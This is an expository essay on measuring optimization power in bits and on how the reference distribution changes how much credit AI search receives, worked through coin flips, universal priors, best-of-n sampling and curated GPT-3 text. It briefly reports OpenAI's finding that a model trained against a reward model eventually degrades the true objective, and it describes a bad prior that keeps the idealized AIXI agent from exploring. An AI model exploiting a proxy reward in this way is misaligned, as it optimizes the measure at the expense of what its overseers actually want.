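# How the choice of reference distribution changes the number of bits credited to AI search

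## Counting an outcome's improbability in bits

Optimization power measures how improbable a result would have been without the process that produced it. It is expressed in bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the measure in 2008 in two blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, to quantify the power of a mind or of a mindlike process such as natural selection. The score always depends on a reference distribution, which is the probability distribution assumed for what would have happened without the process. Changing this distribution can move the score of the same answer from hundreds of bits to fewer than ten.

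An AI often generates many candidate designs or drafts, discards most of them and shows k of them to a person, who picks one. An observer might then say that the AI did "many bits of search" while the person added at most log₂ k bits. The limit for the person is correct because identifying one option out of k takes at most log₂ k bits, which is 2 for four options, 3 for eight and about 10 for a thousand. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen counted bits this way for an AI-generated illustration. Branwen counted under 2 bits for each round of picking the best of four images, under 20 for five to ten such rounds, and under 65 for everything he put into the picture, including the prompt and style settings. These are upper bounds, since a predictable choice carries less information than an unpredictable one. The AI's "many bits" have no such upper bound, and the phrase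 is meaningless until someone defines how to count them.

### The definition and its two inputs

Yudkowsky's definition uses a preference ordering and a measure over the possible outcomes. The ordering ranks the outcomes from worst to best and may contain ties. The measure assigns a size to each set of outcomes; with finitely many outcomes, this can be the number of outcomes in the set. The target region for an outcome is the set of all outcomes ranked equal to it or higher. The outcome's score in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the whole space that the target region occupies.

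Suppose there are eight equally likely states, ranked from X0 (worst) to X7 (best). If a system brings about X6, two of the eight states, X6 and X7, are at least as good as the outcome. The fraction is 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. X7 would score 3 bits, X4 would score 1, and X0 would score 0 because every state is at least as good as the worst one.

The calculation uses only the outcomes' ranks. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who reviewed several such measures in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), find this unsatisfying. They tried weighting each outcome by how much its utility exceeds the worst outcome's, but found that adding one terrible outcome with probability zero could make the score arbitrarily low, a defect the rank-only measure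 does not have.

A score of b bits means that the target region has probability 2^−b, so someone drawing outcomes at random needs about 2^b draws on average to land in it. Ten bits correspond to roughly a thousand draws and 20 bits to roughly a million. *Optimization* accordingly describes 20 bits of power as enough to hit a one-in-a-million target. The chance of landing in the region at least once in 2^b draws is about 63%.

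The score measures how rare the result is among random tries, regardless of how much work the AI did to find it. A program that blindly tests a million candidates and an engineer who writes down an equally good answer in a minute get the same 20 bits. Commenters on both of Yudkowsky's posts complained about this, and one pointed out that if evaluations used no resources, the "best" algorithm would usually be exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's answer, in *Optimization*, is to use optimization power to measure the result, and to measure intelligence by dividing that power by the resources used. The phrase "many bits of search" is therefore slightly misleading, because the amount of search is measured by the number of candidates tested or the computing time.

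### From counting to a default distribution

Counting treats every outcome as equally likely, which is seldom a sensible belief about the world. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel replace the count with a default distribution p, which stands for one's beliefs about the outcome if one does nothing, or if one takes some default action. The optimization power of an outcome x becomes

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome drawn from p is at least as good as x).

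Two bits now mean that the default probability of doing this well was 1/4, however many outcomes there are. An action with uncertain results gets the average of OP(x) over its possible results. If p is uniform over a finite list of outcomes, the formula reduces to the original count.

In the discussion under the post, MacDermott illustrated the definition with a robot that tidies a room. The owner puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1/2048, so if the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. The score measures the gap between the actual room and the room as it would have been without the robot, not doubt about the robot. It rises as the owner becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy. If that default chance were one in a million, the same result would score about 20 bits. For readers uneasy about imagined alternatives, MacDermott suggested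 a controlled experiment that sets up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without.

### A region, an exact output and a distance

People often quote two other quantities measured in bits in place of optimization power. The surprisal of an output is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of that exact output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the outputs of the process under study, of the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under that process and its probability under the reference distribution. Neither quantity takes preferences into account, and the KL divergence describes the process as a whole rather than any single result.

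Thirty flips of a coin separate the three. Every exact sequence of heads and tails has probability 2^−30 under a fair coin, hence a surprisal of 30 bits. Suppose that the person watching wants as many heads as possible. The optimization power then depends on how many heads came up:

| Heads in 30 flips | Surprisal of the exact sequence | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 bits | 0.001 bits |
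| 15 | 30 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 23 | 30 bits | 8.6 bits |
| 30 | 30 bits | 30 bits |

The target region always contains the output, so optimization power can never exceed surprisal. The two are equal only when no other outcome is as good. Yudkowsky uses a random-looking run of 30 coin flips to ask how one can know that no mind wanted exactly that string. An observer who picks the preference ordering after seeing the result can turn any surprisal into optimization power, so the ordering has to be fixed beforehand. Surprisal can also exceed optimization power in images. An image file takes many bits to specify exactly, but, as Branwen notes, a careless AI image is full of unpredictable squiggles that nobody cares about. These add to the surprisal without shrinking the target region.

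A coin that lands heads three times in four has a KL divergence of 5.7 bits from the fair coin over thirty flips, and it typically yields 22 or 23 heads. A coin that lands tails three times in four has the same divergence, but its typical result of 7 or 8 heads scores almost zero bits. A process can therefore move far from the reference distribution in a direction that nobody wants. However, any process that always lands in a given target region must have a KL divergence at least as large as the region's optimization power. It reaches that minimum when it follows the reference distribution conditioned on landing in the region.

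### What no optimization at all scores

On Yudkowsky's scale, a process that does no optimizing can still score above zero, because even a random draw usually beats some of the possible outcomes. Some formal treatments instead build in a zero point. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for example, defines an optimizer as a map that takes a starting distribution and an amount of power, and requires that zero power leave the distribution unchanged.

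Suppose an outcome is drawn from the reference distribution itself, and U is the probability of doing at least as well. If outcomes vary continuously, without ties, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a tenth of draws land in the best tenth. The score is −log₂ U, and its average is the integral of −log₂ u from 0 to 1, which equals 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Half of these draws score above 1 bit, and one in eight scores above 3. With eight equally likely states, the average is lower, about 1.09 bits, because each state's target region includes the state itself.

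Statisticians apply the same arithmetic to p-values. A p-value is the probability, under a hypothesis and its background assumptions, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend reporting −log₂ p, which they call the S-value, so that readers can compare a result with a run of heads in fair coin tosses. A p-value of 0.05 gives 4.3 bits, which is hardly more surprising than four heads in a row. Replacing "extreme" with "good" in the definition of the p-value turns the S-value into optimization power. When the hypothesis and assumptions hold, a valid p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so the S-value also averages 1.44 bits.

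Measuring how much a person adds by picking among an AI's proposals requires subtracting the floor, the 1.44 bits that a single random draw scores on average. If eight proposals are independent random draws and the person takes the best, the winner scores 3.9 bits on average, more than the log₂ 8 = 3 bits that the person can add at most. Subtracting the floor leaves 2.5 bits as the person's contribution.

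The floor matters even more when someone adds up scores. Bits from independent tasks add because the probabilities multiply. A result in the best quarter on one task (2 bits) and the best eighth on another (3 bits) has one chance in 32 of arising by default, which is 5 bits. Mansournia, Nazemipour and Etminan (2022), in *P-value, compatibility, and S-value*, add bits the same way, crediting two independent studies, each with p = 0.05, with 4.3 + 4.3 = 8.6 bits. But Rafi and Greenland caution that the expected total grows with the number of studies even when there is no effect, so the total has to be judged against a distribution that grows too. A system that draws at random on a hundred separate tasks scores about 144 bits on average without optimizing anything.

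The simple sum also assumes that the target region is results at least this good on *both* tasks. Someone who cares about a combined score would also accept results that are worse on one task but sufficiently better on the other, which enlarges the region. For the two studies, the chance of a product of p-values at least this small is about 0.017, which is 5.8 bits instead of 8.6. The sum is an upper limit on the bits for any overall ranking that never counts an improvement on either task as a loss.

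A high score does not settle whether an optimizer was at work, because that also depends on how probable the outcome is given an optimizer, and the reference distribution does not give that probability. Yudkowsky treats highly optimized events as strong evidence for a process that produces them, but a commenter gave a counterexample. If any optimizer in the domain is known to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though a random draw would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

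### The input left to the user

Yudkowsky calls the reference distribution "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities", but his definition does not specify which measure. *Optimization* compares a Toyota Corolla first with all possible arrangements of its roughly 10^29 atoms, then with all running vehicles that one could build from those atoms, then with the ways of mixing up the parts of its air conditioner. Each comparison would give the same car a different number of bits. Adding bad alternatives raises the score, and a person who finds a solution obvious will hardly think it improbable. The phrase "without the optimizer" is also unclear when the optimizer is part of the world whose outcomes one is ranking.

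*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the formal space of candidates, everything an AI system could in principle output, from the part it can reach, and argues that most claims of optimality hold only within the reachable part. The same distinction matters when counting bits, because a score calculated over the formal space credits the AI for avoiding candidates it would never have produced.

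In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic held that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem, basically". Another commenter thought that every measure needs a default distribution, and that any measure said to work without one contains a hidden choice of default. Both remarks seem correct. For the AI that shows a person eight drafts, the number of bits depends on where the drafts would have come from if the AI had not searched.

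## Uniform and simplicity-weighted distributions over strings

The simplest reference distribution for an AI that writes text makes every string of a given length equally likely. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, such as the characters of a paragraph or computer program. There are 2^8,000 strings of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, so an answer of that length scores 8,000 bits if no other string is at least as good. If a million strings were at least as good, the answer would still score about 7,980 bits.

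The figures are this large because nearly all of the 2^8,000 strings are gibberish, and good answers look very different from them. A distribution that favors words over gibberish, or working programs over random characters, gives good answers more probability and so lowers their score. With N strings, the uniform distribution gives each one a surprisal of log₂ N bits. But any other distribution gives at least one string a higher surprisal, so the uniform distribution does not always produce the highest score. In practice, the strings that lose probability are mostly ones that nobody wants.

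Some processes do draw almost uniformly, as when laboratories assemble random protein sequences, but a game left alone receives no key presses. If a player enters 10,000 bits through the keyboard in an online game, the player can score up to 10,000 bits under the uniform distribution over inputs. If the reference is instead the game left alone, any result that requires a key press has probability zero and an infinite score. Neither score is a good measure of the player's skill. A more useful comparison would be with someone who presses keys out of habit. A statistical model that predicts each key from the previous few could approximate this behavior.

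### The same answer in a larger space

Tim Tyler, an early critic of Yudkowsky's measure, objected that the score rises when the space of possible solutions grows, even if the problem gets no harder. Suppose an agent wants to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer accepts ten digits, there are 10^10 possible outputs and the agent scores 33 bits. The same 0 scores 66 bits if the printer accepts twenty digits. A similar problem arises when the agent looks for the smallest prime above one million. The answer, 1,000,003, scores 30 bits among the numbers up to a billion and 40 bits among the numbers up to a trillion.

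The choice of alphabet has a similar effect. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, point out that squaring the number of symbols in an alphabet halves the length of every text, and they correct for this by multiplying the length by the logarithm of the number of symbols. The correction works when the two alphabets can express exactly the same texts. It does not help when the larger alphabet also admits texts that the smaller one excludes. The table gives the score of a 1,000-character text in plain lowercase letters, on the assumption that no other text would do:

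| Symbols allowed | Number of symbols | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters and the space | 27 | 4,755 bits |
| Characters on an English keyboard | 95 | 6,570 bits |
| All 8-bit characters | 256 | 8,000 bits |
| Unicode, the international standard | about 150,000 | about 17,200 bits |

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the same text is 250 tokens long and the tokens come from a list of 100,000, a uniform distribution over sequences of 250 tokens gives it only about 4,150 bits. The list is mostly fragments that occur in real text, so it excludes much of the gibberish.

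The possible values of a continuous quantity can't be counted, so "uniform" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. Suppose an AI sets the learning rate of a neural network, which controls how far each training step changes the network. The permitted values run from 0.000001 to 1, and the values that work at least as well as the AI's choice are those between 0.0001 and 0.0002. If all permitted values are equally likely, the probability of landing in that range is about 1 in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits. If instead the logarithm of the learning rate is uniform, so that each factor of ten is equally likely, the probability is about 1 in 20, which is 4.3 bits. Engineers usually search on the logarithmic scale, but the definition of optimization power doesn't require it.

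Joseph Bertrand published the classic example of this difficulty in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints uniformly along the circumference gives 1/3. Choosing the distance of its midpoint from the center uniformly gives 1/2, and choosing the midpoint uniformly over the area of the disc gives 1/4. If longer chords are better, a chord exactly as long as the triangle's side therefore scores 1.6, 1 or 2 bits, respectively.

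The physicist Edwin Jaynes met the same difficulty when he extended entropy, the average surprisal of a distribution, from discrete to continuous quantities. The obvious formula, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, changes with the coordinates and can even be negative. Jaynes instead used −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx, where m is an "invariant measure" that transforms together with p, so that their ratio, and therefore the result, is the same in any coordinates. But someone still has to choose m, which serves as a reference distribution. Jaynes also argued that Bertrand's question has a definite answer if the chords come from straws thrown at the circle from a distance. The thrower's aim is too poor for a slight shift or enlargement of the circle to affect the result, and only the probability 1/2 fits that condition. The argument succeeds because it describes how the chords arise. For an AI's answers, the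 corresponding step would be to describe how answers arise without the search.

### Text that the compiler ignores

In some domains, padding does not raise the score. For example, most programming languages allow comments, which the compiler skips. Suppose an l-bit program solves a problem and a c-bit marker opens a comment. Nearly any text can follow the marker without affecting what the program does. Among all strings of a given length n greater than l + c, the fraction that starts with the program and the marker is 2^−(l+c), regardless of n. If the user cares only about what the program does, nearly all of these strings belong to the target region, so the region's probability is at least about 2^−(l+c) and the optimization power is at most about l + c bits.

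The word "nearly" is needed because some texts close the comment by accident. If the closing marker is two 8-bit characters, it appears about once in every 65,000 characters of random text, so a very long random comment will probably end too early. Putting the text after a command that makes the compiler stop reading avoids the problem. The typesetting language LaTeX, for example, ignores everything after the command that ends the document.

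The bound holds for every solution, so the shortest one gives the tightest limit. The surprisal of an exact string has no such limit because it grows by 8 bits with every additional character. The same reasoning resolves the problem with Tyler's printer if the printer has a key that ends the number and ignores anything typed afterward. With ten digit keys and this end key, the sequence "0, end" has probability 1/121, so printing 0 scores at most 6.9 bits however many digits the printer accepts.

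Müller uses a formal version of this argument in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. He considers computers that, if they produce an output from an input x, produce the same output from every extension of x. Of the 2^n inputs of length n, 2^(n−|x|) begin with x, where |x| is the length of x in bits. The share of inputs that produce a given output therefore settles at a fixed value as n grows, instead of shrinking to zero.

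The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far surprisal and optimization power can differ. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted two rewritten versions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the theorem statements are identical to those of the original. If a line has 40 characters of 8 bits each, which is only an assumption,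 the surprisals under a uniform distribution are as follows:

| Version of the proof | Lines | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 5.4 billion bits |
| Readable rewrite | 300,000 | 96 million bits |
| Compact rewrite | 76,000 | 24 million bits |

If surprisal measured achievement, the compact proof would be a 220 times smaller achievement than the original. Counting comments would add about 6 million bits to the compact version, based on the 95,000 non-blank lines, comments included, that Jay (2026) gives in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

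If a file counts as a success whenever Lean accepts it as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, all three versions have the same target region and hence the same score. That score was never above about 24 million bits, even when the only known proof had 17 million lines. The rewrite lowered the best known upper bound without changing the score, and a shorter proof would lower the bound again. It was hard to tell in advance how much of the original was unnecessary. Jay reports that volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove at most about 8 percent, and that their trimmed version never compiled.

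All of this depends on a preference ordering that does not penalize junk. A mathematician who wants to read the proof would rank a file with a million lines of random comments far below the compact version, so such files would fall outside the target region. An essay has no place for text that its readers will skip, so every random sentence makes it worse. The essay's target region still contains many strings, because words have synonyms and sentences can be reordered, but no simple formula gives the region's size.

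### Weighting strings by the programs that print them

The comment argument replaces the length of an answer by the length of its shortest working version. The universal prior extends this to strings of every kind, including essays and images, by measuring how short a program can print them. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines it with a universal machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The machine reads random bits, as if someone were choosing its program by tossing a fair coin, and the universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. For complete outputs, Müller uses the closely related quantity

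P(s) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p that print s and then stop.

A program of 100 bits contributes 2^−100 to the sum, which is the probability that 100 coin tosses produce exactly those bits. A string of a million zeros is far more probable than a string of a million coin tosses, because a short loop prints the zeros, while the shortest program for the coin tosses almost certainly has to contain them. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total probability below 1.

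The Kolmogorov complexity of s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints s. Leonid Levin's coding theorem is that K(s) equals −log₂ P(s), where P is the universal prior, up to a constant that does not depend on s. One half of the theorem is immediate, because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum that defines P(s), so P(s) is at least 2^−K(s). The other half is that a string with no short program cannot be probable just because a huge number of long programs print it. If P(s) is large, a computer can discover this by running all programs in parallel and adding up the contributions of those that print s. It can then reserve a code word of about −log₂ P(s) bits for s. The code word and the fixed program that decodes it together form a short program for s.

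The immediate half is enough to bound optimization power. The target region is at least as probable as any string in it, so the score is at most the length of the shortest program that prints an acceptable answer. Padding now has almost no effect. For Tyler's agent, the programs that print ten zeros and twenty zeros differ in length by only a few bits.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the theorem that M(x) ≥ 2^−K(ρ) · ρ(x) for every distribution ρ that a computer can approximate, where M is the universal prior and K(ρ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ρ. A score under the universal prior can therefore exceed the score under ρ by at most K(ρ) bits. The uniform distribution over strings of a given length has a very short program, so the universal prior can never give a much higher score than the uniform distribution. For a language model,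 K(ρ) may be billions of bits, because a program for the model has to contain its parameters or the means of producing them. The bound is then very loose, and a language model's distribution can give scores far below those of the universal prior.

The universal prior ignores running time, so an answer that a computer can check scores at most about as many bits as it takes to write down the check. For example, a program can go through all Lean files in order of length, check each one and print the first that proves the Riemann hypothesis. Since a proof exists, this program will eventually stop, although no physical computer could run it to the end. The program needs only the proof checker, the necessary definitions and a short loop. If these came to 10,000 lines of 40 characters, the score would be at most 3.2 million bits instead of 24 million, and lowering it would not have required a search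 for a cleverer proof.

The same trick works with the uniform distribution over Lean files, because Lean lets a file define new proof-searching commands. If the user sets no limit on compile time, a short file containing an exhaustive search could count as a proof. A reasonable limit excludes such a file. Jay gives compile times of 21 hours on a powerful server for the original proof and one to two hours on an ordinary machine for the compact one, so a one-day limit on such a server would admit both.

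Another remedy is to count running time. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention a variant of complexity, due to Levin, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Going through all files of up to 24 million bits takes on the order of 2^24,000,000 steps, whose base-2 logarithm is 24 million. Exhaustive search then counts for at least as many bits as writing the proof into the program.

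### A constant that depends on the machine

K(s) and P(s) depend on the universal machine, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove it by numbering all programming languages and constructing a machine U that reads e zeros and a 1, then runs the remaining bits as a program in language number e. If A is that language, adding this prefix of e + 1 bits turns any program in A into a program for U, so K_U(s) is at most K_A(s) + e + 1. A shorter code for e would shorten the prefix. The prefix acts as an interpreter for A, and its length does not depend on s.

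The same argument applies to target regions. If a prefix of k bits makes machine U behave like machine V, every program for V has a counterpart for U that is k bits longer and therefore 2^−k times as probable. The probability of a target region on U is then at least 2^−k times its probability on V, so the score on U is at most k bits higher. If another prefix makes V behave like U, the two scores differ by at most the length of the longer prefix.

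Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the claim. In a 1965 paper quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the theory's founders, expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits. He regarded the complexity of *War and Peace*, whose shortest program must be millions of bits long, as practically unique. A discrepancy of 300 bits also matters little for a score of 24 million. But suppose an AI's answer scores 30 bits on one machine, and translating to or from a second machine needs prefixes of up to 300 bits. The theorem then allows any score from 0 to 330 bits on the second machine. In *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, Delahaye and Zenil (2008) likewise warn that the range of possible constants is wide enough to greatly affect calculations of actual complexities.

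Comparing two answers on the same machine does not remove the constant, because a machine can have a short program for one answer and none for the other. In an extreme example from Müller, a string of a million coin tosses has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on an ordinary machine. A second machine prints this string when its input is 0 and behaves like the ordinary machine when its input starts with 1. The second machine is just as universal, but it gives the string a probability of at least 1/2, so the string's surprisal falls from about a million bits to at most one.

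Nobody would choose this machine in good faith, but software libraries have a milder form of the same effect. The 76,000-line proof relies on Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics. Jay describes the original proof as seven times the size of Mathlib, which puts Mathlib at about 2.5 million lines, or 800 million bits at the rate used above. Without the library, the proof would also have to contain whatever parts of Mathlib it uses. If Mathlib's maintainers added the Riemann hypothesis to the library, anyone could prove it by citing the theorem in one line, for about 320 bits. The dependence on the choice of reference is a bigger problem for short answers. A sorting program takes one command in a language with a sorting function and perhaps a dozen lines in one without, and neither language is obviously the correct reference.

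Müller tried to find a natural machine using the fact that contrived machines are hard to imitate. The machine with the stored coin tosses can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller considered a random walk in which each machine reads a random bit and turns into whichever machine it then imitates. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, contrived machines would be rare, and averaging over all machines, weighted by these frequencies, would give a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine. Müller proved that no such frequencies exist. There is a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that starts at M₁ has a probability of at least 0.288 of following this sequence forever.

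Restricting the walk to certain sets of machines produces stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the set. Müller doubts that any other method can succeed, because one can always rename the objects that the strings describe. For example, a description of a gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first. A computer can translate between the two descriptions, and neither is more correct. Choosing a universal machine is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing an alphabet or a coordinate system.

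Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice of universal prior can badly distort an agent's behavior. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that assigns a universal prior to all computable environments and acts to maximize its expected reward. Changing the machine that defines the prior changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant, but there is no such guarantee for AIXI. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), Leike and Hutter construct an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from the policy. A universal prior that puts half its weight on this environment makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as the expected reward stays above a small threshold ε. The agent therefore never explores, and never learns that departing from the policy would not have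 ended its reward.

The machine behind this prior can imitate the ordinary machine after a prefix of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits for ε = 0.001. The ordinary machine needs a longer prefix to imitate this one, because the prefix must describe the policy. Leike and Hutter note that requiring short prefixes in both directions only moves the problem to the machine used for the comparison.

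The choice of universal machine most affects the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. With a suitable machine, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Optimization power is less sensitive because it is a logarithm. Making a region a thousand times more probable lowers its score by about 10 bits, while the same change in the weight of one environment can move an average reward from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

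### A universal prior over policies

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy counts this dependence among the main limitations of the Legg–Hutter measure. Kosoy's own measure of goal-directedness places a universal prior over policies. When the goal and the beliefs about the environment are fixed, it is essentially optimization power, where the outcomes are policies and each policy π has weight 2^−K(π). The target region is the set of policies that achieve at least as much of the goal as the policy being scored, and the score is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes one of them.

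An observer of an unfamiliar system does not know its goal, and any behavior is optimal for *some* goal. One could say that a stone wants to lie exactly where it is. Kosoy therefore subtracts the cost of describing the goal and the beliefs:

g = K(shortest policy that does at least as well) − K(goal) − D(beliefs).

D is a KL divergence that measures how far the beliefs are from a universal prior over environments. The policy's score is the highest g that any choice of goal and beliefs can give. A contrived goal such as "do exactly what this policy does" takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so its g is about zero. The score is high only if the goal is much simpler to state than to achieve. Tyler's printing agent scores zero because "print 0" is at least as short as "print the smallest number you can".

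Exhaustive search is a problem here too. A program that plays chess perfectly by examining every possible position is hardly longer than the rules of the game, so if the measure ignores computation, even a perfect player would score close to zero. Kosoy's second version of the measure replaces program length with a weighted sum of several quantities, including memory and the logarithm of the running time. Kosoy takes the logarithm so that a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the sum as writing n bits into the program. Chess has roughly 10^45 legal positions. If the sum includes only program length and running time, with one bit for each doubling of the time, examining all the positions adds about 150 bits. No chess player could then score much more than 150 bits, because exhaustive search would be an equally good policy with about that total.

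Kosoy expects high scores to be as rare among random policies as high optimization power is among random outcomes. For any computable way of drawing policies at random, the probability of scoring at least g should approach zero as g grows. Changing the universal machine changes Kosoy's measure by at most a constant, as with Kolmogorov complexity. A chess player's 150 bits could therefore disappear on a different but equally reasonable machine.

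## The language model's own output distribution

A language model's *model prior* is the distribution of its outputs for a given prompt and sampling settings, before any search or selection. If one sample from this distribution lands in the target region with probability p, reaching that region scores log₂(1/p) bits. This is the most that can be credited to search, because a search that succeeds with probability s raises the chance of success by a factor of s/p, and s cannot exceed 1.

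A result that the model would produce once in a million samples scores only about 20 bits, whereas a uniform distribution over strings often gives thousands. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the preceding tokens. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Branwen puts highly predictable English at perhaps less than half a bit per character. At that rate, a text of 1,000 characters has a surprisal below 500 bits, compared with 8,000 under the uniform distribution. Its optimization power is lower still if many other texts would be equally good.

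The practical advantage of this reference distribution is that anyone with access to the model can sample from it and work out what the samples cost. If generating and checking a draft costs one cent, reaching a 10-bit result by sampling costs about $10 on average, a 20-bit result about $10,000 and a 30-bit result about $10 million. A claim about how many bits search contributed can therefore be translated into an expected cost, and a skeptic can test smaller claims by paying for the samples.

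### Picking the best of n samples

The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one ranked highest. Let u be the fraction of the model prior that an output beats. If there are no ties and every single output is very improbable, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for one draw. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the model prior:

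KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For n = 64, the formula gives 4.159 − 0.984, or about 3.17 nats, which is 4.58 bits.

The KL divergence of best-of-64 sampling from the model prior is less than log₂ 64 = 6 bits because the best of 64 samples falls in the top 64th of the prior only 63.5% of the time. A process whose output always fell there would have a KL divergence of at least 6 bits. The winner's average optimization power is 6.8 bits, or 5.4 after subtracting the 1.44 bits expected from a single random draw. A figure for best-of-n is therefore ambiguous unless it is identified as either the KL divergence or the winner's average optimization power.

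The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the number of samples best-of-n needs grows exponentially with the divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes summarization models trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The training typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, before performance on the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence.

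*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With n = 64 and δ equal to one in a million, this limit is 0.008 nats.

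The formula can greatly overstate the divergence when answers are short. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, from one half to 1, so the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however many samples one draws. The formula gives 4.58 bits for 64 samples, and its value keeps growing with more samples. A similar limit applies when a checker only marks answers as right or wrong. If a quarter of the model's answers are right, picking a right one adds at most 2 bits, even from a thousand samples.

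### Paying for selection one bit at a time

Writers who published text from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, often kept only the best of several samples. The blogger Lsusr did this in a dialogue with a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing one side and using GPT-3 for the other. One reader felt misled because the selection had hidden GPT-3's inability to stay coherent over long passages. To show the difference, Lsusr posted five unselected replies to each of two prompts. The replies to the second prompt ranged from a bare "Yes" to a long ramble about notecards.

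A commenter proposed measuring how impressive curated GPT-3 text is by the KL divergence of the published outputs from the outputs that GPT-3 produces on its own. The more bits of selection a person applies, the less one can learn about the model from the text. To estimate the divergence, the person repeatedly splits the distribution of possible outputs into two equally likely halves. Choosing a half adds 1 bit, and letting a coin decide adds none. Generating three possible paragraphs and then either keeping one or going back to the previous position counts as 2 bits, because there are four options.

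Choosing one half of the distribution counts as 1 bit because it doubles the probability of everything in that half, whereas picking the half by coin flip leaves the distribution unchanged. For a choice among samples, the count is an upper bound on the divergence. When a person picks one of four samples, no output can become more than four times as likely, so the divergence is at most 2 bits. If the person always picks the best of the four by a fixed ranking, the best-of-n formula gives 0.92 bits. A story made of 30 paragraphs, each the best of four, would count as 60 bits under the protocol, although its actual divergence is at most 28.

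A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten noted a similar practice by Janus, who published stories written with GPT models and usually reported the bits of selection, counting 2 bits for picking one of four completions. The reader wasn't sure whether the count included text that Janus had inserted by hand. Under the commenter's definition it should, because forcing the model to continue from a given phrase adds that phrase's surprisal to the count. A ten-word insertion to which the model assigned low probability could easily add more bits than 20 rounds of picking one of four.

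Selecting in stages also needs far fewer samples than selecting once at the end. Ten successive choices among four paragraphs amount to 20 bits of selection and require 40 samples. Finding an equally rare ten-paragraph text by sampling complete texts would take about a million samples. This works only if the person can tell after each paragraph which continuation is promising.

Branwen's count of under 65 bits for one illustration, made with the image generator Midjourney, applies the same kind of accounting to images. It breaks down as follows:

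| Branwen's contribution | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| About 9,000 earlier image ratings, used to personalize the model | 13 |
| A style reference, one of perhaps 1,000 | 9 |
| A text prompt of about 40 characters | 20 |
| Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images | 20 |
| Erasing and regenerating about a ninth of the image | 2.1 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging the image | 1 |

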